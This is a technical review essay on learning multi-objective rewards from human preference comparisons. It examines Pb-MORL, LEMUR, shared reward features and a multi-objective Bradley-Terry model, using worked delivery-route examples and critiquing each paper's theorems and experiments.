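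The system then recalculates the reward vector for every step in the buffer, because the stored rewards came from the old reward model. Without this relabelling, the agent would learn partly from rewards that later answers had already corrected. Finally, the agent updates its policy using envelope Q-learning, a standard algorithm for vector rewards, and the cycle repeats.

Mu, Luan and Jia collect answers throughout training because a reward model trained once on a small dataset can overfit it and then mislead the agent. They also draw the pairs from behaviour close to the current policy's, so the rater's effort goes where the agent needs accurate rewards. The finished policy needs no retraining when priorities change, so a battery operator, for example, can raise the weight on cost while electricity is expensive and lower it afterwards.

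### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's four theorems all assume a perfect rater, who can compare any two segments of any finite length under any weights. This rater's preferences are transitive, never change over time, and reflect a true vector reward whose weighted value at each step is at most r_max.

Theorems 1 and 2 are about a procedure that tries each weighting in a grid and keeps every policy that is best or tied for best under at least one of them. Theorem 1 states that every policy it keeps is on the Pareto front, provided the segments are long enough. Theorem 2 states that if the front is convex, the procedure finds all of it. For the four routes, a grid with speed weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 finds B, C and A, but a grid with only 0 and 1 misses C. The paper deals with this by assuming that a small change in weights never changes the best policy. That can't be true at a switching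 point such as 0.6, but the argument still works if the grid includes a weight from the range where each policy wins. Theorem 1 also has an exception when one component has all the weight. A route scoring (10, −3) ties with A at a speed weight of 1, so the procedure keeps it even though A dominates it.

"Long enough" can be very long. Rewards after the end of a segment could in principle reverse the comparison, so Mu, Luan and Jia calculate a length H that rules this out:

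H ≥ log( δ(1 − γ) / 2r_max ) / log γ

Here δ is the smallest difference in weighted return between any two segments the rater compares. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and δ equal to r_max, the formula gives 528 steps, while the experiments used segments of 3 to 10 steps. The formula describes the worst case, so short segments may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

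Theorem 3 covers fronts of any shape. In the earlier case, C scores (4.5, 4.5) but never has the highest weighted sum, so the grid procedure misses it. Using only the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which means asking about one named objective at a time, solves this. A beats C only on speed, B beats C only on safety, and no route beats C on both, so C belongs on the front. The question about named objectives is therefore a special case of the trade-off question, and it is more useful here.

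However, Theorem 3 doesn't describe what the trained system does. Its procedure compares every possible policy with every other, which is feasible for four routes but not for a neural network. Mu, Luan and Jia's trained system maximises weighted sums, so under those rewards it would never aim for C. The proofs also judge policies by single segments, but in a random environment one lucky run can make the worse policy look better.

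Theorem 4 shows that if the reward model agrees with the rater on segments of every length, then the policy that maximises the model's weighted return is the one the rater would consider best under those weights. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since the theorem assumes that the learning problem has already been solved. None of the theorems gives the number of answers needed to get close to such agreement.

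### The experiments

Mu, Luan and Jia tested the system on five simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. A scripted rater answered the questions by adding up the true rewards in each segment, applying the stated weights and always picking the segment with the higher total. They compared the system with an oracle, the same envelope Q-learning algorithm trained directly on the true vector reward. They measured expected utility, the average utility over randomly drawn weights, and hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that the learned policies dominate.

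Three tasks were standard benchmarks, including Deep Sea Treasure and Fruit Tree. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine chooses between small treasures nearby and larger ones that take longer to reach. The system performed about as well as the oracle on expected utility. In Fruit Tree, the agent descends a binary tree to a fruit with six nutritional values, and the system matched the oracle on expected utility and beat it on hypervolume.

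The method did less well on Resource Gathering, where the agent has to bring home gold or a gem from a small grid and each meeting with an enemy carries a 10% risk of death. Expected utility was close to optimal, but hypervolume was weaker. Mu, Luan and Jia suggest that the learned reward was imprecise in rare cases, because returns in this task can only be 0, 1 or −1. The two measures can differ because a gap at the edge of the front may affect few of the randomly drawn weights but still remove a noticeable part of the volume.

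They built the fourth task themselves. The agent charges and discharges an energy store to meet demand, balancing the cost of electricity against wear on the store. The system beat the oracle on expected utility and matched it on hypervolume. In the fifth task, a car on a three-lane highway should drive fast, keep to the right and avoid collisions. Here the system beat the oracle on both measures. The oracle improved at first, then got much worse and recovered only slowly.

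Mu, Luan and Jia say the system won because preferences guide the agent more flexibly than a fixed reward. But the scripted rater calculated every answer from the same reward that the oracle received in full, so the answers can't have given the system any information about the task that the oracle lacked. The final scores also came from that reward, and a perfectly trained oracle would have had the highest possible expected utility. The system must therefore have won because its learned reward was easier to optimise.

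The highway results fit this explanation. The true reward penalises a collision only when it happens, and Mu, Luan and Jia suspect that the oracle first learned to drive aggressively and then had to start again. A model trained on segments of three or six steps may spread the penalty over the moments before the crash, so the agent would be penalised sooner. They didn't test this directly, but one could train the oracle on a smoothed version of the true reward and see whether the difference disappears. Real people might well know things that a designer's formula leaves out, but this experiment can't show that, because the formula generated the answers.

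### The cost of asking under many weights

A program can answer the 3,000 questions in one round of Pb-MORL in a moment, but a person would need about seven and a half hours. That estimate is based on a small trial by Adikari and colleagues, in which two members of the research team each compared 200 pairs of clips in just under half an hour. Using the same two clips for all ten questions about a pair would save viewing time. However, each question could take longer to answer than in the trial, where people had simple instructions, such as to prefer fast movement, and didn't have to apply ten different sets of weights.

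One round is also a small part of the total. The system collects new answers every 500 iterations over a million steps of training, but the paper doesn't specify how many steps make up an iteration. Training would take 40 rounds and 120,000 answers if an iteration were a full 50-step episode of the energy task, or six million answers if it were a single step.

Some of those answers are redundant. With two objectives, a consistent rater's preference between two clips can switch at most once as the weight on speed rises from 0 to 1. Two questions, about the lowest and highest of the ten weights, are enough if the preference never switches. If it does, repeatedly halving the interval finds the switch, and all ten answers can be worked out from at most six questions in total. Mu, Luan and Jia suggest choosing questions more actively in future work. Their experiments show that the method works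 when answers are plentiful and error-free, but do not show whether it would work with as many answers as people could realistically give.

### Treating conflicting raters as different weights

An appendix to the paper applies the method to raters who disagree. Some people prefer aggressive driving and others prefer caution. Mu, Luan and Jia believe such conflicts can be treated as a multi-objective problem, with a policy that adapts to different weights.

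The delivery routes show why this is attractive. Rater 1 prefers A to C and rater 2 prefers C to A, which is a contradiction if both answers go into one ordinary reward. Now attach rater 1's profile of (0.8, 0.2) to the first answer and rater 2's profile of (0.2, 0.8) to the second. Their answer probabilities correspond to weighted gaps of 2 and −4:

0.8x + 0.2y = 2

0.2x + 0.8y = −4

The solution is again x = 4 and y = −6. The disagreement helps here because two people with different priorities reveal more about the routes than either could alone.

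This works only if the learner knows the profiles, but raters' weights aren't known in advance. If the developer records both answers under equal weights, the equations contradict each other, and the best-fitting model gives A a 45% chance of winning, as if the routes were almost equally good. Smaller errors also distort the result. If the developer records the profiles as (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the solution becomes x = 14 and y = −16, which greatly exaggerates the differences between the routes and lowers the speed weight at which A overtakes C from 0.6 to 0.53.

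The raters must also agree about everything except the weights. If rater 2 thinks route A is dangerous because of a junction that rater 1 considers harmless, they disagree about the safety score itself, and no choice of weights will represent that correctly. Weights also can't represent a rater who refuses any route below a minimum level of safety, because that rule isn't a weighted sum.

Mu, Luan and Jia tested none of this, because all their experiments used a single scripted rater that applied the weights given in each question. Adikari and colleagues later compared their own system, LEMUR, with Pb-MORL using two conflicting scripted raters. Pb-MORL produced lower returns for the raters, most clearly on two simulated robots, a hopper and a running cheetah. LEMUR's hypervolume was about 60% higher on the hopper, but the two systems were within one standard deviation of each other on the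 other three tasks.

Adikari and colleagues blame the pooled reward model, which they say has to average over conflicting labels. That would be true if the model wasn't given the weights behind each answer, but with those weights the labels needn't have conflicted, as the two equations show. Their description of the experiment doesn't settle which case applies. In one appendix they write that each rater answered under fixed personal weights, "exactly as in LEMUR", but in another they write that LEMUR's raters answered under weights drawn at random around their profiles. With fixed weights, two raters could supply only two equations per pair for the hopper's three objectives, so one direction would have remained undetermined even with correctly recorded profiles.

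## What happens when each rater gets a separate reward model?

A weight-conditioned reward model can learn from raters who disagree, as long as each answer comes with the right weights. Training a separate reward model on each rater's answers also avoids contradictions, because rater 1's "A over C" and rater 2's "C over A" never enter the same loss. LEMUR, which Adikari and colleagues published in July 2026, applies this approach to control tasks. It learns one reward per rater while the agent trains, and returns a set of policies that make different trade-offs between the raters' rewards.

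### From exploration to six policies

A robot that acts at random mostly falls over, and clips of this give raters little to judge. LEMUR therefore begins without feedback and rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward in state s is log ‖s − sₖ‖, where sₖ is the k-th nearest state to s in the agent's memory. After 50,000 to 100,000 steps, depending on the task, the agent has a buffer of varied behaviour.

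LEMUR then asks each rater to compare pairs of 50-step clips drawn at random from this buffer. It asks more questions at regular intervals, but every clip still comes from the exploration phase, so the raters could answer all the questions before the policies start to train. Because they never see what those policies do, if a policy learns a behaviour that the reward model overrates, no later answer will correct the mistake directly. Pb-MORL, the system in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead draws clips close to the current policy's behaviour.

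Each rater j has a reward model R̂ⱼ that predicts a vector with one number for each of the d objectives. It trains on that rater's answers alone, with the same weight-conditioned loss as Pb-MORL. The system draws the weights for each question from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random weights that add up to 1:

ω⁽ⁿ⁾ ~ Dir(κωⱼ)

The draws average to the rater's profile ωⱼ, and a larger κ keeps them closer to it. Adikari and colleagues set κ to 30, which would give Rater 1 in the delivery example a weight on speed between about 0.73 and 0.87 in two questions out of three. Because the weights vary, the answers can constrain more than one weighted sum of the components.

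To get rater j's reward, the system projects the predicted vector back onto the rater's own profile:

r̂ⱼ(s, a) = ωⱼ · R̂ⱼ(s, a)

Errors in the components often cancel at this step. Suppose rater 1's model puts the gaps between A and C at 3.5 for speed and −4 for safety, when the true gaps are 4 and −6. Both are wrong, but the weighted gap, 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.2 × 4 = 2, is correct. With equal weights, the model's gap would be −0.25 instead of the true −1, but LEMUR only uses the projection onto the rater's profile.

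The agent trains on a reward vector made by stacking the projected rewards of the m raters. With perfect reward models, route A has the vector (8, 2) and route C has (6, 6). Like Pb-MORL, the system recalculates this vector for every stored step after each update of the reward models.

The agent is a population of six policies. MORL/D, an existing multi-objective algorithm, gives each one its own policy weight w over the raters and trains it on w · r̂, and all six learn from a shared memory of experience. MORL/D also adjusts the weights during training, although fixed weights worked equally well on the one task where Adikari and colleagues compared the two. With evenly spaced weights, the six policies for the delivery robot would be:

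| Weight on rater 1 | Resulting weight on speed | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | C |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | C |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | A |
| 1 | 0.80 | A |

### Trade-offs outside the raters' range

However many policies the population contains, the weight on speed stays within the raters' range of 0.2 to 0.8. The same limit applies to any number of raters and objectives, because uⱼ = ωⱼ · r gives

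Σⱼ wⱼuⱼ = Σⱼ wⱼ(ωⱼ · r) = (Σⱼ wⱼωⱼ) · r

The policy weights wⱼ are never negative and add up to 1, so the bracket on the right is a weighted average of the raters' profiles. If one rater's learned reward has a larger scale than the other's, the average moves towards that rater's profile but stays between the two.

Suppose a courier firm later wants to use the delivery robot and puts a weight of 0.9 on speed. The reckless route from earlier, which scores (11, −5), is worth 9.4 to the firm, compared with 9 for route A, but LEMUR would never have trained a policy to take the reckless route. The two original raters lose nothing, but anyone with priorities outside their range has to use the nearest policy in the set.

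The range was quite narrow in the four environments that Adikari and colleagues used: a lunar lander, a one-legged hopping robot, a two-legged running robot known as the cheetah, and a robot arm that closes a drawer.

| Environment | Objective | First rater's weight | Second rater's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-LunarLander | progress towards the pad | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| | saving main-engine fuel | 0.3 | 0.05 |
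| | saving side-engine fuel | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| | landing outcome | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| MO-Hopper | forward velocity | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| | jump height | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| | saving energy | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MO-Cheetah | forward velocity | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| | saving energy | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| MO-MetaWorld | closing the drawer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| | moving with little effort | 0.4 | 0.6 |

On the cheetah, every policy gives velocity a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. On the hopper, the weight on energy never rises above 0.2, so no policy is trained for someone who cares mainly about energy. On the lander, all policies share the same weights for progress and landing and differ only in which engine's fuel they save. Both of the lander's raters give the landing outcome a weight of just 0.05, which doesn't match Adikari and colleagues' description of them as one who wants precise landings and one who wants to save fuel.

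A developer can widen the range of available policies by recruiting raters with more extreme priorities, or by asking someone to answer as if only speed mattered. The choice of raters therefore determines which policies are available to everyone else before anyone chooses a policy weight.

### What the algorithm has to know about each rater

LEMUR needs each rater's profile ωⱼ as an input, both to draw the weights for each question and to turn the predicted vector into that rater's reward. Adikari and colleagues could supply the profiles because they had programmed the scripted raters. With real people, a developer would first have to get these numbers from every rater, on agreed scales. The rater would then have to answer each question under weights slightly different from their own, such as a weight of 0.76 on speed for one pair and 0.83 for the next. Few people could do this reliably.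 If they answered according to their own priorities instead, the system would record the wrong weights with each answer.

Adikari and colleagues reply that earlier multi-objective work also attaches weights to each comparison, and that LEMUR can run without them. They add that a real person's profile is only approximate, and that κ can express the developer's confidence in it. That use of κ would make sense if the rater's true weights were uncertain, but in their experiments the learner knows the exact weights behind every answer.

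Knowing the weights exactly also weakens the case for separate models. All the scripted raters judge the same true reward vector r, so once the weights are known, every answer is evidence about r. One shared model could learn from both raters' answers, twice as much data as each separate model gets, and then project onto each profile. Separate models are justified when raters disagree about something the profiles leave out, such as whether a particular junction is dangerous, but none of the scripted raters disagreed in this way.

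The most useful evidence here comes from a variant in which Adikari and colleagues dropped the profiles and replaced each rater's model with three ordinary networks, each predicting a single number and trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. On the cheetah, this version still improved steadily for both raters. The full version did somewhat better and varied less between runs, perhaps because the extra weights act as a regulariser, though they don't claim to have established why. If the scripted raters still answered under varied weights, the ordinary networks were also trained on slightly inconsistent answers that they had no way to model.

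This simpler variant is the one a developer could use with members of the public. It needs only a record of who gave each answer, and it doesn't assume that anyone's utility is a weighted sum of listed objectives. Adikari and colleagues tested it in just one environment.

### Comparisons with other methods

The main experiments used two scripted raters and five random seeds per environment. Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with five other methods:

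- a "naive" agent trained on one reward model for all the pooled answers
- a "utilitarian" agent trained on the average of the raters' separate rewards
- Pb-MORL, adapted to several raters
- MORAL, which infers each rater's reward from expert demonstrations and then uses comparisons to decide how to combine the rewards
- FPbRL, which learns a vector reward and trains one policy with a formula that favours whoever is worst off

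Adikari and colleagues also trained an oracle, the same agent as LEMUR but with the raters' true utilities instead of learned ones. LEMUR came closest to the oracle for both raters in all four environments, and also in how often the arm closed the drawer. The naive and utilitarian agents hardly improved. On the hopper, MORAL improved at first and then declined. They attribute the decline to MORAL's fixed reward models.

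The scoring favours methods that return several policies. Each rater's score was the best recent return from any policy in the set, so the two raters' scores could come from different policies. Suppose one method offers the delivery raters only routes A and B, and another offers only C. The first scores 8 for each rater and the second scores 6, even though the first contains no compromise. This scoring is reasonable for a product that each customer can set up for themselves, but it does little to show which method is better when the raters must share one robot.

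The scoring also can't explain why the utilitarian agent failed to learn. On the cheetah, the two profiles average to (0.5, 0.5). With evenly spaced weights, LEMUR's two middle policies would put 0.48 and 0.52 on velocity. An agent that can learn with those weights should be able to learn with 0.5, so averaging the rewards is unlikely to have caused the failure. Adikari and colleagues nonetheless take the flat results as support for their view that merging conflicting rewards into one number harms performance.

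Two further tests in the paper suggest another cause, which is that a single agent has no other policies to share experience with. In the first, removing the shared memory hurt LEMUR's performance on the cheetah more than any other change. In the second, all six policies were trained on the same formula favouring the worst-off rater, so the whole population had a single objective, and it did about as well as ordinary LEMUR. Merging the rewards therefore did little damage when the agent kept its population and shared memory. To isolate the effect of averaging, one could train six policies on the average reward with a shared memory and see whether they still fail.

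Adikari and colleagues ran FPbRL with PPO, a learning algorithm that can't reuse old experience, to stay faithful to FPbRL's design, whereas they ran LEMUR with soft actor-critic, which can reuse it. When they switched LEMUR to PPO, it learned far more slowly over the same number of steps, so some of the gap between LEMUR and FPbRL probably comes from the optimiser. Siddique (2026), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that FPbRL learned efficient and fair policies, even from scripted raters who made mistakes.

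The comparison with Pb-MORL is fairer, since both methods had six policies and, except on the lander, the same optimiser. LEMUR had a larger hypervolume on the hopper. On the cheetah, it also found a single policy that served both raters better, as measured by a welfare score that gives the worse-off rater two-thirds of the weight. Under this score, route C is worth 6 and route A is worth ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 8 = 4. LEMUR's best policy by this score averaged 4,886 and Pb-MORL's averaged 3,313. Adikari and colleagues didn't report the score for the naive or utilitarian agents, where it would have been most informative.

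Adikari and colleagues also checked how well the learned rewards ranked individual steps, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for a perfect ranking. LEMUR scored 0.95 and Pb-MORL 0.51 on the hopper, 0.52 and 0.23 on the drawer task, and 0.71 and 0.70 on the cheetah. The researchers say that LEMUR's advantage is largest where the raters' profiles conflict most. That fits the hopper, but the drawer task and the cheetah have identical profiles, so something else must explain why LEMUR's advantage is larger on the drawer task.

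Finally, they tried to get a compromise policy without training one, by averaging the parameters of a network that suited the first rater and one that suited the second, as some researchers do with language models. On the cheetah, the halfway network earned returns of 820 and 498 for the two raters. Networks with an 80:20 mix earned about 2,400 and 1,500. The halfway network was worse for both raters than a policy close to either extreme, so the compromise policy had to be trained separately.

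### Stronger conflict, more raters and worse data

LEMUR did not do much worse with learned rewards than with true ones. On the cheetah, Adikari and colleagues increased the conflict between the two profiles by changing their weights on velocity from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1. LEMUR stayed above 0.9 for both raters at every level of conflict, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the oracle scores 1. On the hopper, it reached 81–87% of the oracle's return with the standard profiles and 86–97% with more extreme ones. It also stayed close to the oracle when the raters largely agreed.

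With three and then four raters on the cheetah, LEMUR again followed the oracle closely. The cheetah has only two objectives, so each extra rater's profile must be a blend of the two most extreme profiles, and that rater's utility is the same blend of the extreme raters' utilities. Adikari and colleagues present this as scaling to more objectives, but the test only shows that the system can train several reward models side by side. A task with four independent objectives, and four raters who each care about a different one, would be much harder.

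LEMUR still performed reasonably well on the cheetah when up to 15% of the answers were reversed, while Pb-MORL got noticeably worse. LEMUR normally used 3,900 answers per rater on this task, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. At the speed of the two people in the human experiment, 3,900 answers would take nearly ten hours and 260 about 40 minutes.

With a budget of 300 answers per rater, the length of the clips mattered more than how they were selected. Single-step clips led to faster learning at first, but progress stopped after about 200,000 steps, and 50-step clips then gave better results. Choosing the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain helped only slightly. Longer clips contain more behaviour, so raters spend more time watching them for the same number of answers.

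In the human experiment, two participants, who were both among the paper's authors, compared cheetah clips over eight sessions. One was told to prefer fast running and the other calm movement with little effort. A policy trained on the first person's answers alone took long, bounding strides, and one trained on the second person's answers crouched and covered less ground. LEMUR produced a policy in between. Adikari and colleagues judged the movements by eye and call the experiment a proof of concept. Both participants knew the method and were acting out assigned preferences, so the experiment shows that the system can learn from people's clicks, but not that it can handle real disagreement between people.

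### Sharing features between raters

LEMUR's reward models share no parameters, so a third rater starts from nothing. This is wasteful if the raters notice the same things and differ only in how much they care about them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn the common part once, from everyone's answers. Their reward for person h is

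r̂ₕ(x, y) = ωₕ · φ(x, y)

Here x is a prompt to a chatbot, y is a response, and φ is a neural network that outputs a list of *reward features*. The features serve as the objectives, but nobody has to name them. The weights ωₕ are like a rater profile, except that the system learns them from the rater's answers and they can be negative.

In training, the system fits φ and all the raters' weights together, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and a record of who gave each answer. For a new rater, it freezes φ and fits only ωₕ. This is logistic regression, so any local optimum is also a global one. If the features for the delivery robot were speed and safety, a new rater would need to give only enough answers to determine two weights.

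Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound that helps to decide how many raters to recruit. It limits the gap between a model's loss on the training answers and its loss across the whole population. With m raters who each give n answers, the main term is proportional to the square root of

(V_within / n + V_between) / m

V_within is the variance of the loss across one person's answers, averaged over people, and V_between is the variance of the average loss from person to person. For a fixed total of mn answers, the first term of the sum stays the same, and only adding raters can reduce the second. LEMUR's cheetah experiment used 7,800 answers from two raters. Collecting the same number from 780 people, ten answers each, would make the second term 390 times smaller.

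The bound is smallest when every rater gives a single answer, but it applies to serving people who were not among the raters. LEMUR is meant to serve its existing raters, and one answer reveals almost nothing about a person's own weights, so collecting a single answer from each rater may not suit it.

For the experiments, Barreto and colleagues took about 61,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and had simulated raters judge them. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length, its share of adverbs, and how many words it repeated from the prompt. The learner didn't know these properties. It trained on 60 raters, learned 32 features, and then had to predict the preferences of 500 new ones:

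| Answers from a new rater | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 90 | 79% |

A pooled reward, which is the same for every rater, was right 63% of the time. For a new rater, a personal reward was less accurate than the pooled one after five answers or fewer, but more accurate after ten. Most of the improvement came within the first 30 answers, although accuracy after 30 answers varied by several percentage points between runs.

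Recording who gave each answer during training was essential. Barreto and colleagues took the pooled reward model, which was trained without rater identities, and fitted only its last layer to each new rater, using ten answers. Accuracy stayed at 63%, evidently because the model had not learned the features that distinguish people. The non-linear method from Park's paper did worse, at 55%, and reached only 57% with 100 answers.

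The simulated raters suited the method unusually well because their preferences were exact weighted sums and they never made mistakes. Barreto and colleagues came a little closer to real people by using published reward models as raters, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on another dataset. They trained on all but one, then adapted to the last with 50 answers. Shared features matched or beat the pooled reward in most cases, but each of these reward models already reflected the average taste of a large group. The researchers had also removed the pairs on which two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority.

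Shared features also offer a way around the limit on LEMUR's range. The courier firm's profile of (0.9, 0.1) isn't between the profiles of the two delivery raters, but it is still a combination of them:

(0.9, 0.1) = 1.17 × (0.8, 0.2) − 0.17 × (0.2, 0.8)

The firm's utility is therefore 1.17 times rater 1's minus 0.17 times rater 2's. The two learned rewards are enough to find the reckless route, but LEMUR misses it because its policy weights can't be negative. Barreto and colleagues point to existing algorithms that can build a policy for any weights supplied after training, though in their experiments they only used the personal reward to choose among 40 ready-made responses. Negative weights need accurate rewards, because multiplying by 1.17 also enlarges the errors in rater 1's reward.

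*LoRe* (2025) presents almost the same model, but each person's weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Each person's reward is therefore a weighted average of the shared rewards, which brings back the limit on range. With only one shared reward, LoRe can't represent two people with opposite tastes.

### Evidence from real raters

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested the idea on people. They removed LoRe's restriction and split each person's weights in two:

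ωₕ = ω̄ + δₕ

Each person's reward has a part common to everyone and a personal deviation, δₕ. Setting every δₕ to zero leaves a single shared reward, so the drop in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributes. The experiments used two datasets of chatbot comparisons that record which person made each comparison. The sample from one of them, Community Alignment, has 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each.

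The personal part added no measurable accuracy. On Community Alignment, the full model correctly predicted about 67% of held-out answers, three points better than the off-the-shelf reward model it started from. Removing the personal deviations changed this by less than a tenth of a point, and restricting the test to the people with the most answers made no difference. For new people with 5 to 50 answers, a personal reward never beat the shared one, and with five answers it was about a point worse. LoRe did worse than the off-the-shelf model. Eldagla and colleagues add that LoRe's own researchers said a data-processing bug had affected the higher accuracies they originally published.

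The method can find personal differences when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues created artificial raters with strongly conflicting preferences, and each rater's own reward model was right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared model. They also added an artificial preference to the second real dataset, and accuracy on it rose from 54% to 83%.

One explanation is that people in these datasets mostly want the same things from a chatbot, and that much of their disagreement is error. Another is that the features used to build the rewards miss real differences between raters. Eldagla and colleagues took these features from inside a reward model trained without rater identities and kept them fixed. Barreto and colleagues found that features of this kind were useless for adapting to individuals, even when the individuals did differ. The planted preferences don't rule this out, because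 they were weighted sums of the same features and so were certain to be visible in them. Learning the features together with the raters' weights, on the same data, would help separate the two explanations.

Neither dataset involves robots, and a hurried customer and a nervous pedestrian may disagree more than two chatbot users do. Before committing to separate reward models, a developer can fit one shared reward and a personal reward for each rater, then compare how well they predict answers left out of the fitting.

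## Can the underlying objectives be recovered from comparisons alone?

A rater who always applies the same profile reveals only one number about each route, its utility. Route A has a utility of 8 for rater 1, as does any route scoring (11, −4) or (8, 8). Swapping one of these routes for another would not change any of rater 1's answers, so the learner cannot tell which one the robot took, however many answers it collects.

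A second rater helps if the learner knows both profiles. If it doesn't, put the profiles in a matrix W with one row per rater, and the routes' scores in a matrix R with one column per route. The raters' utilities are then U = WR, and for any invertible matrix T,

U = WR = (WT⁻¹)(TR)

The answers depend only on U. The learner can therefore change the profiles to WT⁻¹ and the scores to TR without changing the probability of any answer. Here are three explanations of the same answers from the two delivery raters:

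| Rater 1's profile | Rater 2's profile | Route A | Route B | Route C | Route D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 20, −10 | −10, 20 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |

In the last row, for example, rater 1's utility for route A is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10, which is 8 again. Every profile in the table has nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so that requirement doesn't rule out any of the rows. Adding raters doesn't determine the objectives either, because the learner can always move all the profiles closer together and spread the routes' scores further apart to compensate.

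The ambiguity does no harm if a developer only wants to predict each rater's preferences. The shared reward features of Barreto and colleagues have the same ambiguity, and their predictions don't depend on it. But it does affect the Pareto front. The reckless route is on the front under the true scores, but route A dominates it in the middle row, where the scores are the raters' utilities. Under the profiles in the last row, the reckless route's scores are (27, −21), and it is on the front again. A courier firm that asked for a weight of 0.9 on speed would get the reckless route with the true scores and route A with the middle row's scores.

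Knowing the raters' profiles removes the ambiguity if there are as many linearly independent profiles as objectives, because the learner can then solve for R directly. Asking questions under stated weights has the same effect, since the weights serve as a known profile. Measuring one objective with a sensor helps less, because even if the developer has exact speeds, the learned safety score can still be any mixture of speed and safety.

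### Letting the rater decline to choose

A rater might reveal more if given more answers to choose from. Drago and colleagues consider a single rater with four possible answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable because each is better in a different respect. Their analysis does not cover raters who can't decide because, for example, the video is unclear.

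This departs from the usual theory of rational choice, which assumes that a person can always rank two options or call them equal. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave that theory its modern form, had doubts about this assumption. Drago and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who could put off a choice were more consistent than people who had to make one.

When a person can't always choose between options, their preferences form a *partial order*, a ranking with gaps. Every partial order consists of the comparisons on which several complete rankings agree. Speed ranks the delivery routes A, C, D, B and safety ranks them B, C, D, A, so they agree only that C is better than D. The *order dimension* is the smallest number of complete rankings that produce a given partial order, which is two here. Bianconi explains in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference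 Feedback*, the master's thesis that led to the 2026 paper, that the order dimension can't exceed the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable options. That limit is three here, because A, B and C are mutually incomparable. The limit is easy to calculate, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the order dimension itself. The 2026 analysis therefore assumes that the developer already knows the number of objectives and has told the rater what they are.

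The *multi-objective Bradley-Terry model* gives each of the four answers a score. Let Δ be the vector of differences between the first and second trajectories, with one component for each of the d objectives, and let Δ̄ be the mean of those components. The scores are:

- first is better: (Δ₁ + … + Δ_d) / 2
- second is better: −(Δ₁ + … + Δ_d) / 2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ √(Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)²) + β

The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The square root is the *spread* of the differences. It is zero when the first trajectory is ahead by the same amount on every objective, and large when the objectives conflict. The parameters α and β describe how readily the rater says "equal" and "incomparable" in general, and γ describes how sensitive the rater is to conflict. Here γ is not a discount factor and β is not a reliability. There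 are no separate weights because the scale of each objective already reflects how much it matters to the rater.

Suppose the two objectives are speed and safety, with γ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0. If the first route is 4 points ahead on both, the scores are 4, −4, 1 and 0, and the rater prefers it with probability 0.94. If the first route is instead 4 points ahead on speed and 4 behind on safety, both preference scores are 0 and the spread is √32, or about 5.66. The incomparability score is then 2.83, and the rater judges the routes incomparable with probability 0.78.

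| Difference on speed and safety | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 0.94 | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4, −4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 8, 0 | 0.74 | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The last row shows a weakness in the model, which predicts "incomparable" 23% of the time even though the first route is much faster and equally safe, so the rater has no reason to hesitate. This happens because the spread measures how unequal the differences are, even if none of them favours the second route. With two objectives, a clear preference is the more likely answer in such cases if γ is below 0.71. With three objectives, γ has to be between 0.31 and 0.61 for a clear preference to be more likely when one option dominates and "incomparable" to be more likely when the conflict is extreme. With four or more, no value of γ meets both requirements.

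The benefit of the extra answers is easiest to see in two ratios:

log [P(first) / P(second)] = Δ₁ + … + Δ_d

log [P(incomparable) / P(equal)] = γ × spread + β − α

Ordinary comparisons provide only the top equation, which gives the total difference. The other equation adds information about how much the objectives conflict, so one rater with fixed priorities can reveal more than a single weighted sum. If there is only one objective and the rater can't answer "incomparable", the model reduces to a 1970 version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. Removing the answer "equal" as well gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

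### Why the loss cannot be convex

As before, the loss for each answer is −log of the probability the model assigns to that answer. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, this loss is a *convex* function of the difference in reward, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss has no local minimum worse than the global one, where training could get stuck.

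The new model's loss is no longer convex when a rater answers "incomparable". That answer fits differences of (4, −4) and (−4, 4) equally well, with a loss of 0.25 at each, because the rater doesn't say which route is faster and which is safer. If the loss were convex, it would be at most 0.25 at the midpoint, (0, 0). But "incomparable" has a probability of only 0.17 there, and the loss is 1.74.

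A different formula wouldn't help. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can have a convex loss for all four answers and also meet some basic requirements. These include making "equal" the most likely answer when there is no difference, and "incomparable" the most likely when the objectives conflict very strongly.

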